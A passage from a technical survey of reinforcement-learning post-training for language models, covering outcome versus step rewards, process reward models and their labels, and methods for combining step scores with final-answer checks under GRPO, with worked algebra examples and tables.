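*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) considers a model that writes responses of N tokens from a vocabulary of k, where each prompt has exactly one correct response. The model's features are fixed, and training adjusts only a final linear layer. The paper assumes that some setting of this layer scores each correct token higher than the alternatives by a margin γ.

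If the base model gives the correct response with probability at least α, a variant of policy gradient with an outcome reward can raise the success rate to 1 − ε using about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward queries, each of which checks one response. A prompt that the model solves one time in a hundred is therefore not a major obstacle.

The trouble comes from prompts that the base model almost never solves. To bring the average error below 1%, training has to succeed on all but about 1% of prompts, so the cost depends on how likely the correct response is at the first percentile. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the *likelihood quantile*. If the base model does no better than random guessing there, the likelihood is 1/k^N. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the worst-case numbers of reward queries are

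$$\text{outcome reward: }\frac{k^N+1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}\qquad\qquad\text{token-level reward: }\frac{Nk+1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

For ten binary choices, as in the earlier example, k^N is 1,024 and Nk is 20. For 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 32, k^N is more than 10^192 and Nk is 4,096.

Learning from step feedback takes fewer attempts because the learner can get one position right before moving on to the next. The base model only has to give the next correct token a reasonable probability when all the earlier tokens are correct. If that probability is 0.9 at each of 128 positions, the model produces the whole correct response about once in 720,000 attempts, but finds each correct token in 1.1 attempts on average.

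More pretraining doesn't easily solve this problem. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, a base model trained on too few labelled examples to reach an error of ε directly does no better than random guessing at the relevant quantile. With enough examples, the base model already has an error of about ε, which leaves little for outcome training to improve. They call this the base-model barrier. Their lower bound covers any algorithm that learns from outcome rewards, so a better version of policy gradient would not avoid it.

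They also trained a small synthetic model with 128-token responses. For four of the 32 clusters of prompts, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10^−12. Training with outcome rewards left the success rate on these four clusters at zero after 4,000 updates of 1,024 rollouts each, while token-level rewards raised the average success rate.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's evidence from real language models is weaker. On 500 maths problems with 64 attempts each, Qwen3-8B had higher success rates than its base version, but both models failed every attempt on some problems. They take this as a sign that post-training did not enable the model to solve problems its base version could not. However, 64 failures don't show that a success rate is zero, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of outcome rewards from that of the rest of post-training.

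### Recognising a good response and finding one

Jia and colleagues show that a learner can work out which actions deserve reward from total rewards alone, provided that the data already collected contains the good actions. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study how hard it is to find a good response in the first place. They describe the barrier they find as computational rather than statistical. Even with a perfect learned reward model, the policy would still have to search for a response that scores well, and each failed attempt would use a query.

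Foster and colleagues make the same distinction within a single framework, which also uses a linear model. An algorithm that explores deliberately can need few reward labels even when coverage is poor. But the number of responses it must sample still grows with the coverage coefficient, up to a limit set by how strongly training penalises drift from the base model. Common methods such as PPO don't explore deliberately, so they find good responses only by chance.

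The saving in labels depends on the linear structure. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that without it, the number of reward evaluations must also grow in proportion to the coefficient. Foster and colleagues show that under stronger assumptions, exploring token by token makes per-token coverage sufficient.

Real fine-tuning runs satisfy some of these assumptions better than others:

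| Assumption | Typical fine-tuning run |
|---|---|
| The final reward is a sum of step rewards | Plausible for a score that counts milestones, but not for an answer check |
| Different routes lead to the same state | Plausible for a game board or a database, but not when the state is the whole text |
| The base model sometimes succeeds | Usually true once developers have filtered out the hardest problems |
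| Each prompt has one correct response | False for most problems, since many derivations reach the same answer |
| An accurate check exists for every partial response | Rare outside tasks with known steps |

The barrier is usually lower than the assumption of a single correct response suggests. In the algebra problem, any derivation that ends in x = 14 earns the reward, so the success rate can be far higher than the probability of any particular response. Step rewards are also usually less helpful than they appear when we assume an accurate check, because a check against one fixed solution rejects valid alternatives.

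Real training runs are more likely to meet the coverage assumption than any of the others, and when they do, exponential lower bounds for unsolved problems matter little.

### What a particular algorithm achieves

Statistical equivalence means that some algorithm can learn efficiently from totals, and GRPO need not be that algorithm. Jia and colleagues' method compares rollouts across the whole dataset to work out what each step contributed. GRPO does so only where rollouts in a group share an opening. If step rewards beat GRPO's outcome rewards in an experiment, the final rewards may still have contained enough information. Jia and colleagues suspect that any such gap in practice comes from the algorithms. (They also prove that advantages can serve as valid step rewards.)

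Chen and colleagues give an example of a sensible-looking algorithm that never learns the better option. The algorithm first fits step rewards to the totals it has seen and then plans with them. The task has two steps, and only the second choice matters, with option A giving a total of 0.40 and option B giving 0.39. If the algorithm has only tried B, a wrong reward function that gives totals of 0.39 for B and 0.38 for A fits the data perfectly. If it settles on this function, it keeps choosing B and never collects the data that would correct the error. Their own algorithm avoids this problem by choosing the reward function and the plan together, favouring combinations that fit the data and predict a high reward.

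Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse something closer to ordinary outcome training. Their model already has a set of skills and has to learn which one to use at each step. They show that training makes a skill more likely at a given step exactly when this ratio is above 1:

$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{skill used at this step})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{skill not used at this step})}$$

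If the correct skills have a clear enough advantage, the number of updates needed to find the correct sequence grows with the square of its length. This number doesn't include the samples needed to find successes, because the researchers sample each prompt until a response passes.

If the correct skills lack this advantage, training can settle on a wrong sequence even when the model can represent the right one and has plenty of data. Suppose a model attempts the algebra problem either by setting up an equation or by trying small numbers. It makes so many algebra mistakes that setting up an equation works only 5% of the time, while trying numbers works 20% of the time. The ratio for the equation method is 0.25, so outcome training makes the model less likely to use it. If the model's algebra were good enough for the method to work 40% of the time, the ratio would be 2 and the same reward would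 reinforce it.

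## Where do step rewards come from, and what do they measure?

Developers have to produce the accurate step rewards that theorists can assume. They can have a person or a model judge whether each step is *correct*, or they can measure its *promise*, the chance that the policy will reach the right final answer from there. A step can be wrong but promising if the policy tends to correct the mistake, or correct but unpromising if the policy can't do what comes next.

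### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps of model-written solutions to competition maths problems. For most of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first negative step. This takes about as much work as judging the whole solution, since a labeller without a reference answer has to find the first mistake anyway.

The project produced about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Before starting the main part, labellers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions, a threshold that allows a good deal of disagreement.

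A reward model learns little from solutions with obvious mistakes, so the researchers mostly chose solutions to label that their current reward model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. In the main phase, 13% of the solutions reached the correct final answer, but 74% of the labelled steps were correct. In a smaller experiment, where a large reward model replaced the labellers, the researchers estimated that a similar selection rule made the data about 2.6 times as efficient.

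A process reward model trained on these labels reads a solution and predicts, at the end of each step, the probability that the step is correct. To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities:

$$\text{score}=\prod_{k}P(\text{step }k\text{ is correct})$$

Five steps with a probability of 0.95 each multiply to a score of 0.77. In reinforcement learning, each probability can instead serve as the reward for its own step. The trained model scores a whole solution in one pass, so nearly all the work goes into producing the labels. The labels may also transfer poorly to other models. *Math-Shepherd* suggests that labels on GPT-4's solutions were a poor match for the solutions its own, weaker models wrote.

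### Labels from continuations

*Math-Shepherd* replaced human labellers with a second model, called a completer, which continues a solution from each step. Under the paper's "hard estimates", a step is labelled good if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer. The researchers labelled the steps of about 440,000 solutions this way and trained a process reward model on them.

With four continuations per step, the hard estimates agreed with human judgement on 86% of 160 hand-labelled steps from grade-school problems. Agreement fell with more continuations, because each one is another chance to recover from a mistake by luck. If one in ten continuations from a wrong step reaches the right answer, the step would be labelled good 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight. The soft estimates, which are the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, moved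 closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew.

In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that hard estimates are too high and that soft estimates are too low on difficult problems, where the completer fails even when it starts from a good step. Whether soft estimates are too low depends on what one wants to measure, because they can badly underrate a correct step but are an unbiased measure of the completer's chance of success.

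With eight continuations per step, this method needs 80 extra rollouts for a ten-step solution. Yuan and colleagues put its total computation at 38.8 times that needed to train an outcome reward model. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the computation by using a binary search to find the first mistake. It samples continuations from the middle of a solution, then searches the second half if any of them succeeds and the first half otherwise. Ten steps then take at most four rounds, or 32 continuations.

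Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, do without a reward model. During training, they sample K continuations (nine by default) from each step of the policy's own rollouts, and credit the step with the change in the average reward:

$$\hat V(s_k)=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}R(\eta_j),\qquad \hat A_k=\hat V(s_k)-\hat V(s_{k-1})$$

Here s<sub>k</sub> is the solution up to the end of step k, and each η<sub>j</sub> is a continuation from it. For the last step, the actual reward replaces the estimate. The credit is right on average but noisy. When the true chance of success is one half, an estimate from nine continuations has a standard deviation of 0.17, while Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success. The method therefore relies on errors averaging out over many rollouts. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the extra sampling made each training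 iteration take up to twice as long as in standard PPO.

### Progress under a separate policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, also reward the change in the chance of success, but they measure it with a different policy, the prover. If π is the policy in training and μ is the prover, the effective reward for step k is

$$Q^{\pi}(s_{k})+\alpha\left[Q^{\mu}(s_k)-Q^{\mu}(s_{k-1})\right]$$

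where Q is the probability that the named policy finishes correctly from that point and α sets the weight of the progress term.

If the policy were its own prover, the progress term would only scale the average update. Subtracting a baseline from the first term turns it into the policy's own progress without changing the average update. The whole expression is then (1 + α) times that progress, so the average update points in the same direction as with an outcome reward alone. For the same reason, VinePPO's Monte-Carlo credit doesn't change the update's average direction, but it does make the update less noisy, which can speed up learning a lot.

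A useful prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. A weak one fails from almost every step and a very strong one succeeds from almost every step, so either way the measured progress is close to zero. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the policy improves in one update. The bound rises with how sharply the prover distinguishes between the policy's possible steps, and falls if the steps that are good for the prover differ too much from those that are good for the policy. The second condition fits the failure Prakash and Buvanesh saw on the graph puzzles, where stronger provers gave plenty of non-zero credit but the policy still didn't learn.

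One simple prover is *best-of-K*, which samples K attempts from the policy and keeps a correct one, if any. If the policy succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. When Setlur and colleagues used progress to guide a search by a 2-billion-parameter model, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for a 9-billion-parameter policy, although the policy soon outperformed the prover. The researchers trained a model to predict progress before reinforcement learning began, so they didn't have to sample continuations during it. When the budget for the model's training data was small, sampling many different solutions worked better than sampling many continuations from each step.

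### One solution marked in three ways

Suppose the policy writes this solution to the algebra problem, in which the correct answer is 14:

1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. So 5x = 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 7.
4. So x = 7.
5. Check: 7/14 is 1/2, not 2/5. Line 3 should have 6x − 14.
6. So 5x = 6x − 14, and x = 14.

Line 3 contains a mistake, which line 5 corrects. Suppose also that two of eight rollouts succeed from the problem alone, with the successes from each later point shown below. The progress column is calculated with a best-of-four prover, assuming that these fractions are the policy's true chances of success.

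| Line | Correctness label | Soft Monte-Carlo score | Hard Monte-Carlo score | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 3/8 | 1 | +0.16 |
| 2 | Positive | 4/8 | 1 | +0.09 |
| 3 | Negative | 1/8 | 1 | −0.52 |
| 4 | None | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | None | 6/8 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 6 | None | 8/8 | 1 | below +0.01 |

Lightman and colleagues' procedure stops labelling at line 3, so the model gets no credit for catching its own mistake. The rule Uesato and colleagues used would mark lines 3 to 6 as incorrect, including the line that fixes the problem. A labeller who judged each line separately would approve lines 5 and 6. Anyone collecting correctness labels therefore has to decide how to treat the lines after a mistake, and the decision matters more for models that often check their own work.

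The hard Monte-Carlo score misses the mistake in line 3 because one continuation recovers from it. The soft score drops at line 3 and stays low at line 4, even though line 4 did no further damage. Line 4 also gets a lower soft score than line 1, largely because it starts from a worse position. Progress scores separate a line's own effect from the effect of earlier lines, so they penalize line 3 and give most of the credit to line 5.

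Setlur and colleagues defend this way of marking by arguing that a policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it discovers an answer, so rewarding only correct steps could hinder it. The argument is persuasive if only the final answer matters, but less so if people will read and rely on the working, which would still contain the mistakes the policy recovered from.

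### Why promise adds no independent judgement

*Math-Shepherd*, VinePPO and progress rewards all derive their scores from checks of final answers. *FreePRM* (2025) describes Monte-Carlo labelling and its relatives as inferring the correctness of steps backwards from outcomes. The arithmetic makes this clear. When we add up the policy's own progress over a whole rollout, the intermediate values cancel:

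$$\sum_{k=1}^{H}\left[V(s_k)-V(s_{k-1})\right]=R-V(s_0)$$

The right-hand side is the final reward minus the policy's success rate on the problem. This is the advantage of the whole rollout if the success rate is the baseline. In the example it is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The step rewards for the six lines are +0.125, +0.125, −0.375, 0, +0.625 and +0.25, which add up to 0.75.

The extra continuations provide new information about which steps mattered, but the same answer check scores all of them. If the check accepts a lucky guess or rejects a correct answer in an unusual format, the error carries over into the step rewards. A human or a judge model that reads the steps might catch the error.

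Because Monte-Carlo rewards depend on outcomes, they also can't help when every continuation fails, whereas a correctness label would still separate lines 1 and 2 from line 3. *VeriGate* (2026) uses a process reward model only when no rollout in the group passes the verifier. Even a process reward model trained on Monte-Carlo labels might help here, because it could apply what it learned from problems where some continuations succeeded.

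### Step rewards without continuations

Several methods estimate promise without sampling continuations. Yuan and colleagues obtain *implicit* step rewards by training a reward model only on whether whole responses are correct. They define its score for a response y as a log-ratio between two language models, one in training (φ) and one fixed as a reference:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

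The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Training fits only the total to the outcome label, and the terms for a step's tokens are then added up to give that step's reward. With β = 0.05, as in the experiments, if the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the token contributes 0.05 × ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ +0.035. This resembles the conversion Jia and colleagues analysed, which also fits step rewards to known totals.

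Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of step scores up to any step equals a kind of average of the final score over the reference model's continuations. This average gives extra weight to high-scoring continuations and lies between the soft and hard estimates of the final score. However, the identity holds for any two language models, including untrained ones, so it guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the model's score for the whole response, but not that either is accurate.

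The researchers needed only 33,000 maths prompts with eight graded solutions each for training, but scoring normally requires running both models. Adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels to the training data brought no improvement. This surprised the researchers, but it makes sense if step labels derived from final answers add little information to those answers.

PRIME, a later method, retrains the implicit reward model on the outcomes of each new batch so that the model keeps up with the changing policy (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). Liu, Wang and colleagues adapt the idea to agents in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025). They argue that token-level rewards are too noisy over long tasks, so they give one reward to each action together with the reasoning before it. Their reward model learns from pairs of better and worse rollouts, so the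 method also works for open-ended conversations if some model can rank the results.

If developers know the correct answer, they can also watch how likely the policy thinks it is. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, split a rollout into segments, each with about the same number of tokens at which the policy was especially uncertain. At the end of each segment they append the correct answer y* and read off its probability, which takes one extra pass of the model per rollout. The advantage for segment k of rollout i is

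$$A_{i,k}=R_i-\bar R+1.2\left[\pi(y^*\mid x,z_{\le k})-\pi(y^*\mid x,z_{<k})\right]$$

where R̄ is the average reward in the group and z<sub>≤k</sub> is the reasoning up to the end of segment k.

This measures the chance that the model would answer correctly if it had to stop reasoning immediately, which is slightly different from promise. A correct equation early in the algebra problem might make "14" only slightly more likely, even if the policy would almost always go on to solve the problem, so the method could give good early steps too little credit. But it can detect changes that are too small to find by sampling. Eight continuations will rarely distinguish a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.01, while the model's output gives both numbers exactly. The bracketed term can therefore produce an update even when every rollout in the group fails.

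That update would be small because the probability rises by only 0.009. In *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead use the change in log probability, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 gets the same reward as one from 0.1 to 1. They give every token a reward, and show that a token gets a high reward if the model would have been more likely to write it when given the answer.

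### Judge models

A language model can also label the steps. Developers give it the problem and the solution, ask it to judge each step, and use its verdicts either directly as rewards or as labels for training a smaller model. *SCAN* (2025) describes training on these labels as distilling a large model's ability to detect errors into a smaller one. Judging steps this way doesn't require sampling continuations or knowing the answer, so it can also be used for tasks that no program can check.

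The rewards are then only as good as the judge's assessments. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that AI feedback costs much less than human labels but has its own biases, including a preference for the judge's own writing and sensitivity to the order of the candidates.

A model that judges each step doesn't always measure whether the step is correct. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge to assess each step, but the labels it learns from come from final answers. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) sorts these models by design into those that output a score, those that write a judgement and those with implicit rewards. It is hard to tell from the design what the reward measures, because a model that writes a detailed critique of each step may still have learned to predict whether the final answer will be correct. The source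 of the training labels is more informative.

### How accurate are process reward models?

ProcessBench tests whether models can judge the correctness of steps by having them find the first mistake in a maths solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used it to compare training labels from different sources. A model trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples did best, followed by one trained on 860,000 examples labelled by a judge. Monte-Carlo labels did worst, although their dataset was the largest. The human labels covered only one set of competition problems, but the model trained on them also did well on harder ones. When both automatic methods labelled the same data, judge labels beat Monte-Carlo labels on the hard problems, while Monte-Carlo labels did well on grade-school problems.

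*Math-Shepherd* had reached the opposite conclusion about human labels. Its reward model was better than one trained on Lightman and colleagues' data at picking a correct solution from many candidates. It was trained on four times as much data, from solutions much closer to those in the test. The tests also differ, since picking a solution depends on estimating how likely it is to have the right answer, whereas finding the first mistake requires judging whether the steps are correct. In the 2025 comparison, the models trained on human and judge labels were almost equally good at picking solutions, with average scores of 64.9 and 65.3, even though the human labels were better for finding mistakes.

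Researchers can check estimates of a step's chance of success by sampling many more continuations from that step. Kazemnejad and colleagues treated the success rate over 256 continuations as the true value and used it to test the critic that PPO trains to predict this chance. By the end of training, the critic's estimate was within 0.05 of the true value about 65% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for Monte Carlo estimates from nine samples. For most of training, the critic was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps, even though it looked well trained by a standard measure of fit. Perhaps it had learned which problems were easy, which improves the fit but doesn't help to rank steps within one problem.

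*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that precise step labels are still hard to obtain and that a process reward model should be judged by how well a policy learns from it. Wang and colleagues ran such a test by adding an existing process reward model, Skywork, to GRPO. Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks fell from 41.0% to 40.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and rose from 51.2% to 52.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. With their own answer-probability reward, the policies reached 43.6% and 52.3% respectively. Two of the benchmarks are small competition sets, so the differences for the larger policy could easily be noise.

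## How are step rewards combined with a final verdict?

Most training runs that use step rewards also check the final answer, so developers have to decide how to turn two scores into one update. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

$$r=a\,s+(1-a)\,v$$

Here s is the average step score, between 0 and 1, v is the final verdict (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), and a is the weight on the steps. *PRPO* (2026) describes adding the average step score to the outcome reward as common practice, which is the same as setting a to 0.5 and doubling the result. One model can supply both scores. *ScalePRM* (2025), which tries a 40/60 weighting, trains verifiers that judge each step and then the whole solution. The dense score can also come from another source, such as the score *LambdaPO* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds for how closely the model's reasoning overlaps with the wording of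 a reference solution.

### When a wrong answer outranks a right one

A wrong answer with step score s<sub>w</sub> earns a·s<sub>w</sub>, and a right answer with step score s<sub>r</sub> earns a·s<sub>r</sub> + 1 − a. The wrong answer earns more when

$$s_w-s_r>\frac{1-a}{a}$$

Two average scores can differ by at most 1, so this never happens if a is 0.5 or less. If a is above 0.5, whether it happens depends on the scores.

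In the algebra problem, rollout B makes its only mistake in the last of five lines, so its average step score is 0.8. Suppose another rollout, E, gets the first line right, sets up the wrong equation in the second, and then happens to guess 14. Its average step score is 0.2.

| Weight a | Gap needed | Reward for B (wrong) | Reward for E (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

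At a = 0.7, the wrong answer gets the higher reward, so the weight is too high if the aim is right answers. Some people would still be happy with that result, since B's reasoning is much better.

The safe limit of 0.5 applies only to averages. If we add up the step scores instead, B has 4 points and E has 1, and B wins by 1.6 to 1.0 even at a = 0.4. A long enough wrong solution can then outrank any short right one. *PRPO* mentions one implementation that uses a discounted sum. (PURE, another method, uses the lowest step score.)

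### Why a tiny weight can drive the whole update

It would be natural to conclude that a small weight makes the step score a harmless tie-breaker. Under GRPO this is false whenever every rollout in a group has the same verdict. The verdict then adds the same constant to every reward, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. The remaining differences are all proportional to a, but so is the standard deviation that GRPO divides by:

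$$A_i=\frac{a\,(s_i-\bar s)}{a\,\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

If B, C and D are in a group with rollout F, which goes wrong in line 4, and all four fail, the weight cancels.

| Rollout | Step score | Reward at a = 0.4 | Reward at a = 0.04 | GRPO advantage at either weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.032 | +1.26 |
| F | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.024 | +0.63 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.008 | −0.63 |
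| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.26 |

Making the weight ten times smaller changes nothing. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, but it matters only when the rewards are nearly identical.) If we subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, B's advantage is +0.16 at a = 0.4 and +0.016 at a = 0.04, so the weight scales the advantage as intended.

It also works roughly as intended in mixed groups. If we replace F with the correct rollout A, the advantages at a = 0.04 are +1.73 for A and between −0.53 and −0.61 for the others, almost the same as with an answer check alone.

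So the step score's influence depends less on the weight than on how often groups are uniform. With groups of eight and a prompt whose success rate is 0.01, about twelve groups train the policy on the step score alone, at full strength, for every group in which the final answer has any effect.

People want step rewards to do this on hard problems. The answer check gives no signal in those groups, while the step score pushes the policy towards B and away from C, which is probably the right direction. But the same updates will reinforce anything else that earns a wrong answer a high step score, and they also magnify noise. If the four scores were 0.41, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.39, the advantages would be +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a meaningless difference would produce as strong an update as a real one.

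In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that lowering a reward's weight can have very little effect. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct maths answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn. Cancellation may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because changing the weights had just as little effect under their own method, which doesn't cancel them.

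Dropping the division can also fail. When the same researchers tried it on a tool-calling task with one reward for correctness and another for format, the model got the format right 0% of the time, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO.

### Adding step credit to the advantage

Another option is to compute the outcome advantage as usual and then add the step credit to it. Singh and colleagues give each token the credit

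$$c=A+\alpha w$$

where A is the rollout's outcome advantage and w is the step credit, which they centre within each rollout and normalise before applying the weight α. Because the weight comes after the normalisation, it doesn't cancel. In a group where every rollout fails, A is zero and the update is proportional to α.

In its original group, rollout B had an outcome advantage of −0.58. Suppose its four good lines each have a normalised step credit of +0.5 and its last line has −2. With α = 1, the good lines get −0.08 and the last line gets −2.58, so almost all of the penalty falls on the mistake. With α = 5, the good lines get +1.92 and the last line gets −10.58. The average over the five lines is −0.58 in both cases. Centring therefore keeps B below a correct rollout on average, but a large α lets the step credit outweigh the outcome on individual lines.

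When Singh and colleagues combined Monte-Carlo step credit with the final outcome, step-credit weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 gave results within three points of outcome-only training after the same number of updates. A weight of 5 did 12.4 points worse. At that weight, the policy had become much more random and had moved far from the initial model, which suggests that training pushed too hard on the step credit. The direction of the credit was not the cause, since the update stayed closely aligned with an independent estimate of the best direction even as accuracy fell from 25% to 12%.

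*PRPO* similarly adds a shift based on the final answer to every normalised step score. On one maths benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.0% with this method, 71.0% when the average step score was included in the reward instead, and 69.8% with no step scores. The implicit step rewards that Liu, Wang and colleagues designed for agents are also combined with the final outcome reward at the advantage level.

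### Normalising each signal separately

GDPO computes a separate group-relative advantage for each reward, adds these advantages using weights the developer chooses, and rescales the sum across the batch. When every rollout in a group fails, the outcome advantage is zero, but the step advantage keeps its weight.

Normalising the two rewards separately avoids a problem that *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out. If the rewards move in opposite directions, their sum may barely vary, and dividing by its tiny standard deviation turns noise into large advantages. Suppose a group has two rollouts, and the step score has weight a = 0.7 and the final verdict 0.3. A right answer with a step score of 0.3 earns 0.51 and a wrong one with 0.7 earns 0.49, so their advantages are +1 and −1. If the wrong answer's step score were 0.75, it would earn 0.525 and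 the advantages would swap. Separate normalisation with the same weights gives −0.4 to the right answer and +0.4 to the wrong one in both cases, which is steadier but favours the wrong answer.

Even equal weights don't keep right answers ahead, because normalising can magnify small differences in the step scores:

| Rollout | Step score | Outcome advantage | Step advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
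| Right | 0.5 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Right | 0.4 | +1 | −1.41 | −0.41 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | −1 | +1.41 | +0.41 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A gap of 0.2 in the step scores is enough to make the policy less likely to give one of the right answers and more likely to give one of the wrong ones. A plain weighted sum at a = 0.5 would have scored both right answers far above the wrong ones.

In the tool-calling experiment, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. The accuracy and formatting rewards don't conflict much. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, so conflicting preferences still interfere with each other.

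### Counting step scores only when the answer is right

*Correctness gating* makes the step score depend on the final verdict. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about images by searching, multiplies the step score by the verdict, so the reward is the step score if the answer is right and zero if it is wrong. A right answer therefore never earns less than a wrong one, but the two tie if the right answer's step score is zero. *StructReward* (2026) avoids this tie by giving a right answer 0.25 regardless of the working, plus up to about 0.86 for matching reference steps. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.10, for correct formatting.

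Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, use a gate in the second of two training stages. A judge model divides each correct solution into steps and labels each one as useful, mechanical, redundant, an error, or a needless retreat from something correct. The reward is

$$Q=S_u\cdot\Phi\cdot\frac{1}{1+0.5\ln(N+1)}$$

where S<sub>u</sub> is the share of useful steps, Φ is a product of penalties for the other kinds, and N is the number of steps. The judge's instructions classify expanding algebra and doing arithmetic as mechanical. In rollout A, that would make lines 1 and 2 useful and lines 3 to 5 mechanical, for a reward of about 0.20. A solution that wrote the same two useful lines and went straight to x = 14 would earn about 0.39. The gate stops the policy from earning anything for a short wrong answer, but among right answers this reward favours leaving out routine working, whether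 or not a reader would want to see it.

Gating also helps with rewards that are easy to earn. In the GDPO experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers. Accuracy on AIME, a high-school maths competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Without the gate, the model had learned early in training to keep its answers short, sacrificing accuracy.

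The drawback is that a gate removes the signal from groups in which every rollout fails. *HaPRL* and *SCOPE-RL* both acknowledge this. A gated reward can improve solutions that already work, but it can't help a policy reach its first success. (*VeriGate*, which consults its process reward model only when no rollout passes, does the opposite.)

### Comparing right answers only with one another

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines a gate with separate normalisation. It computes the outcome advantage over the whole group and the process advantage over the correct rollouts only, then adds the two. A judge model, given the problem, a reference solution and the policy's response, produces the process score by rating the reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1. *SLIC* (2026) uses the same idea to train models that design analog circuits, comparing a design's measured performance only with that of other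 designs the simulator could measure.

Tan and colleagues compared several ways of using the same judge on a 7-billion-parameter model. These are the best scores on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems:

| Reward | Best score |
|---|---|
| Process score alone | 44.0%, falling later to 2.4% |
| Answer check alone | 46.3% |
| Answer check × process score | 46.7% |
| Separate advantages, process score normalised over all rollouts | 49.6% |
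| Separate advantages, process score normalised over correct rollouts | 51.3% |

When every rollout in a group is correct, multiplying the process score by the verdict leaves the process score unchanged, so GRPO gives exactly the same advantages as PAPO. The PAPO paper partly attributes the weak result for multiplication to a lack of signal in these groups, but the difference must come from mixed groups, where a single normalisation makes the differences among correct answers smaller. The paper's other explanation, that the verdict outweighs the process score in mixed groups, is more convincing.

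They also tested whether any signal that scores correct rollouts differently from one another would be enough. Random scores did worse than plain GRPO, and rewarding length among the correct rollouts reached 47.0% before falling to 40.5%. The judge's ratings therefore seem to matter.

Whether PAPO always gives right answers a higher advantage than wrong ones depends on the group size. Suppose five of eight rollouts are right, and one of the five has worse reasoning than the other four, which all score the same. Its total advantage is −1.23, slightly higher than a wrong answer's −1.29. This is about the smallest gap possible with groups of eight, the size the researchers used. With sixteen rollouts, eight of them right, a single right answer with poor reasoning could get −1.65 while wrong answers get −1.

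### Keeping scores within bands

A gate gives every wrong answer the same score. HERO, the method that Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, ranks the wrong answers too but keeps them all below the right ones. It combines a rule-based verifier with a reward model that gives each complete response a graded score, so its dense signal doesn't distinguish between steps. The method has three parts:

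1. Divide the group into responses that the verifier accepts and responses that it rejects.
2. Within each part, rescale the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Call the result u.
3. Map u into a narrow band around the verdict:

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha u&\text{if rejected}\\(1-\beta)+2\beta u&\text{if accepted}\end{cases}$$

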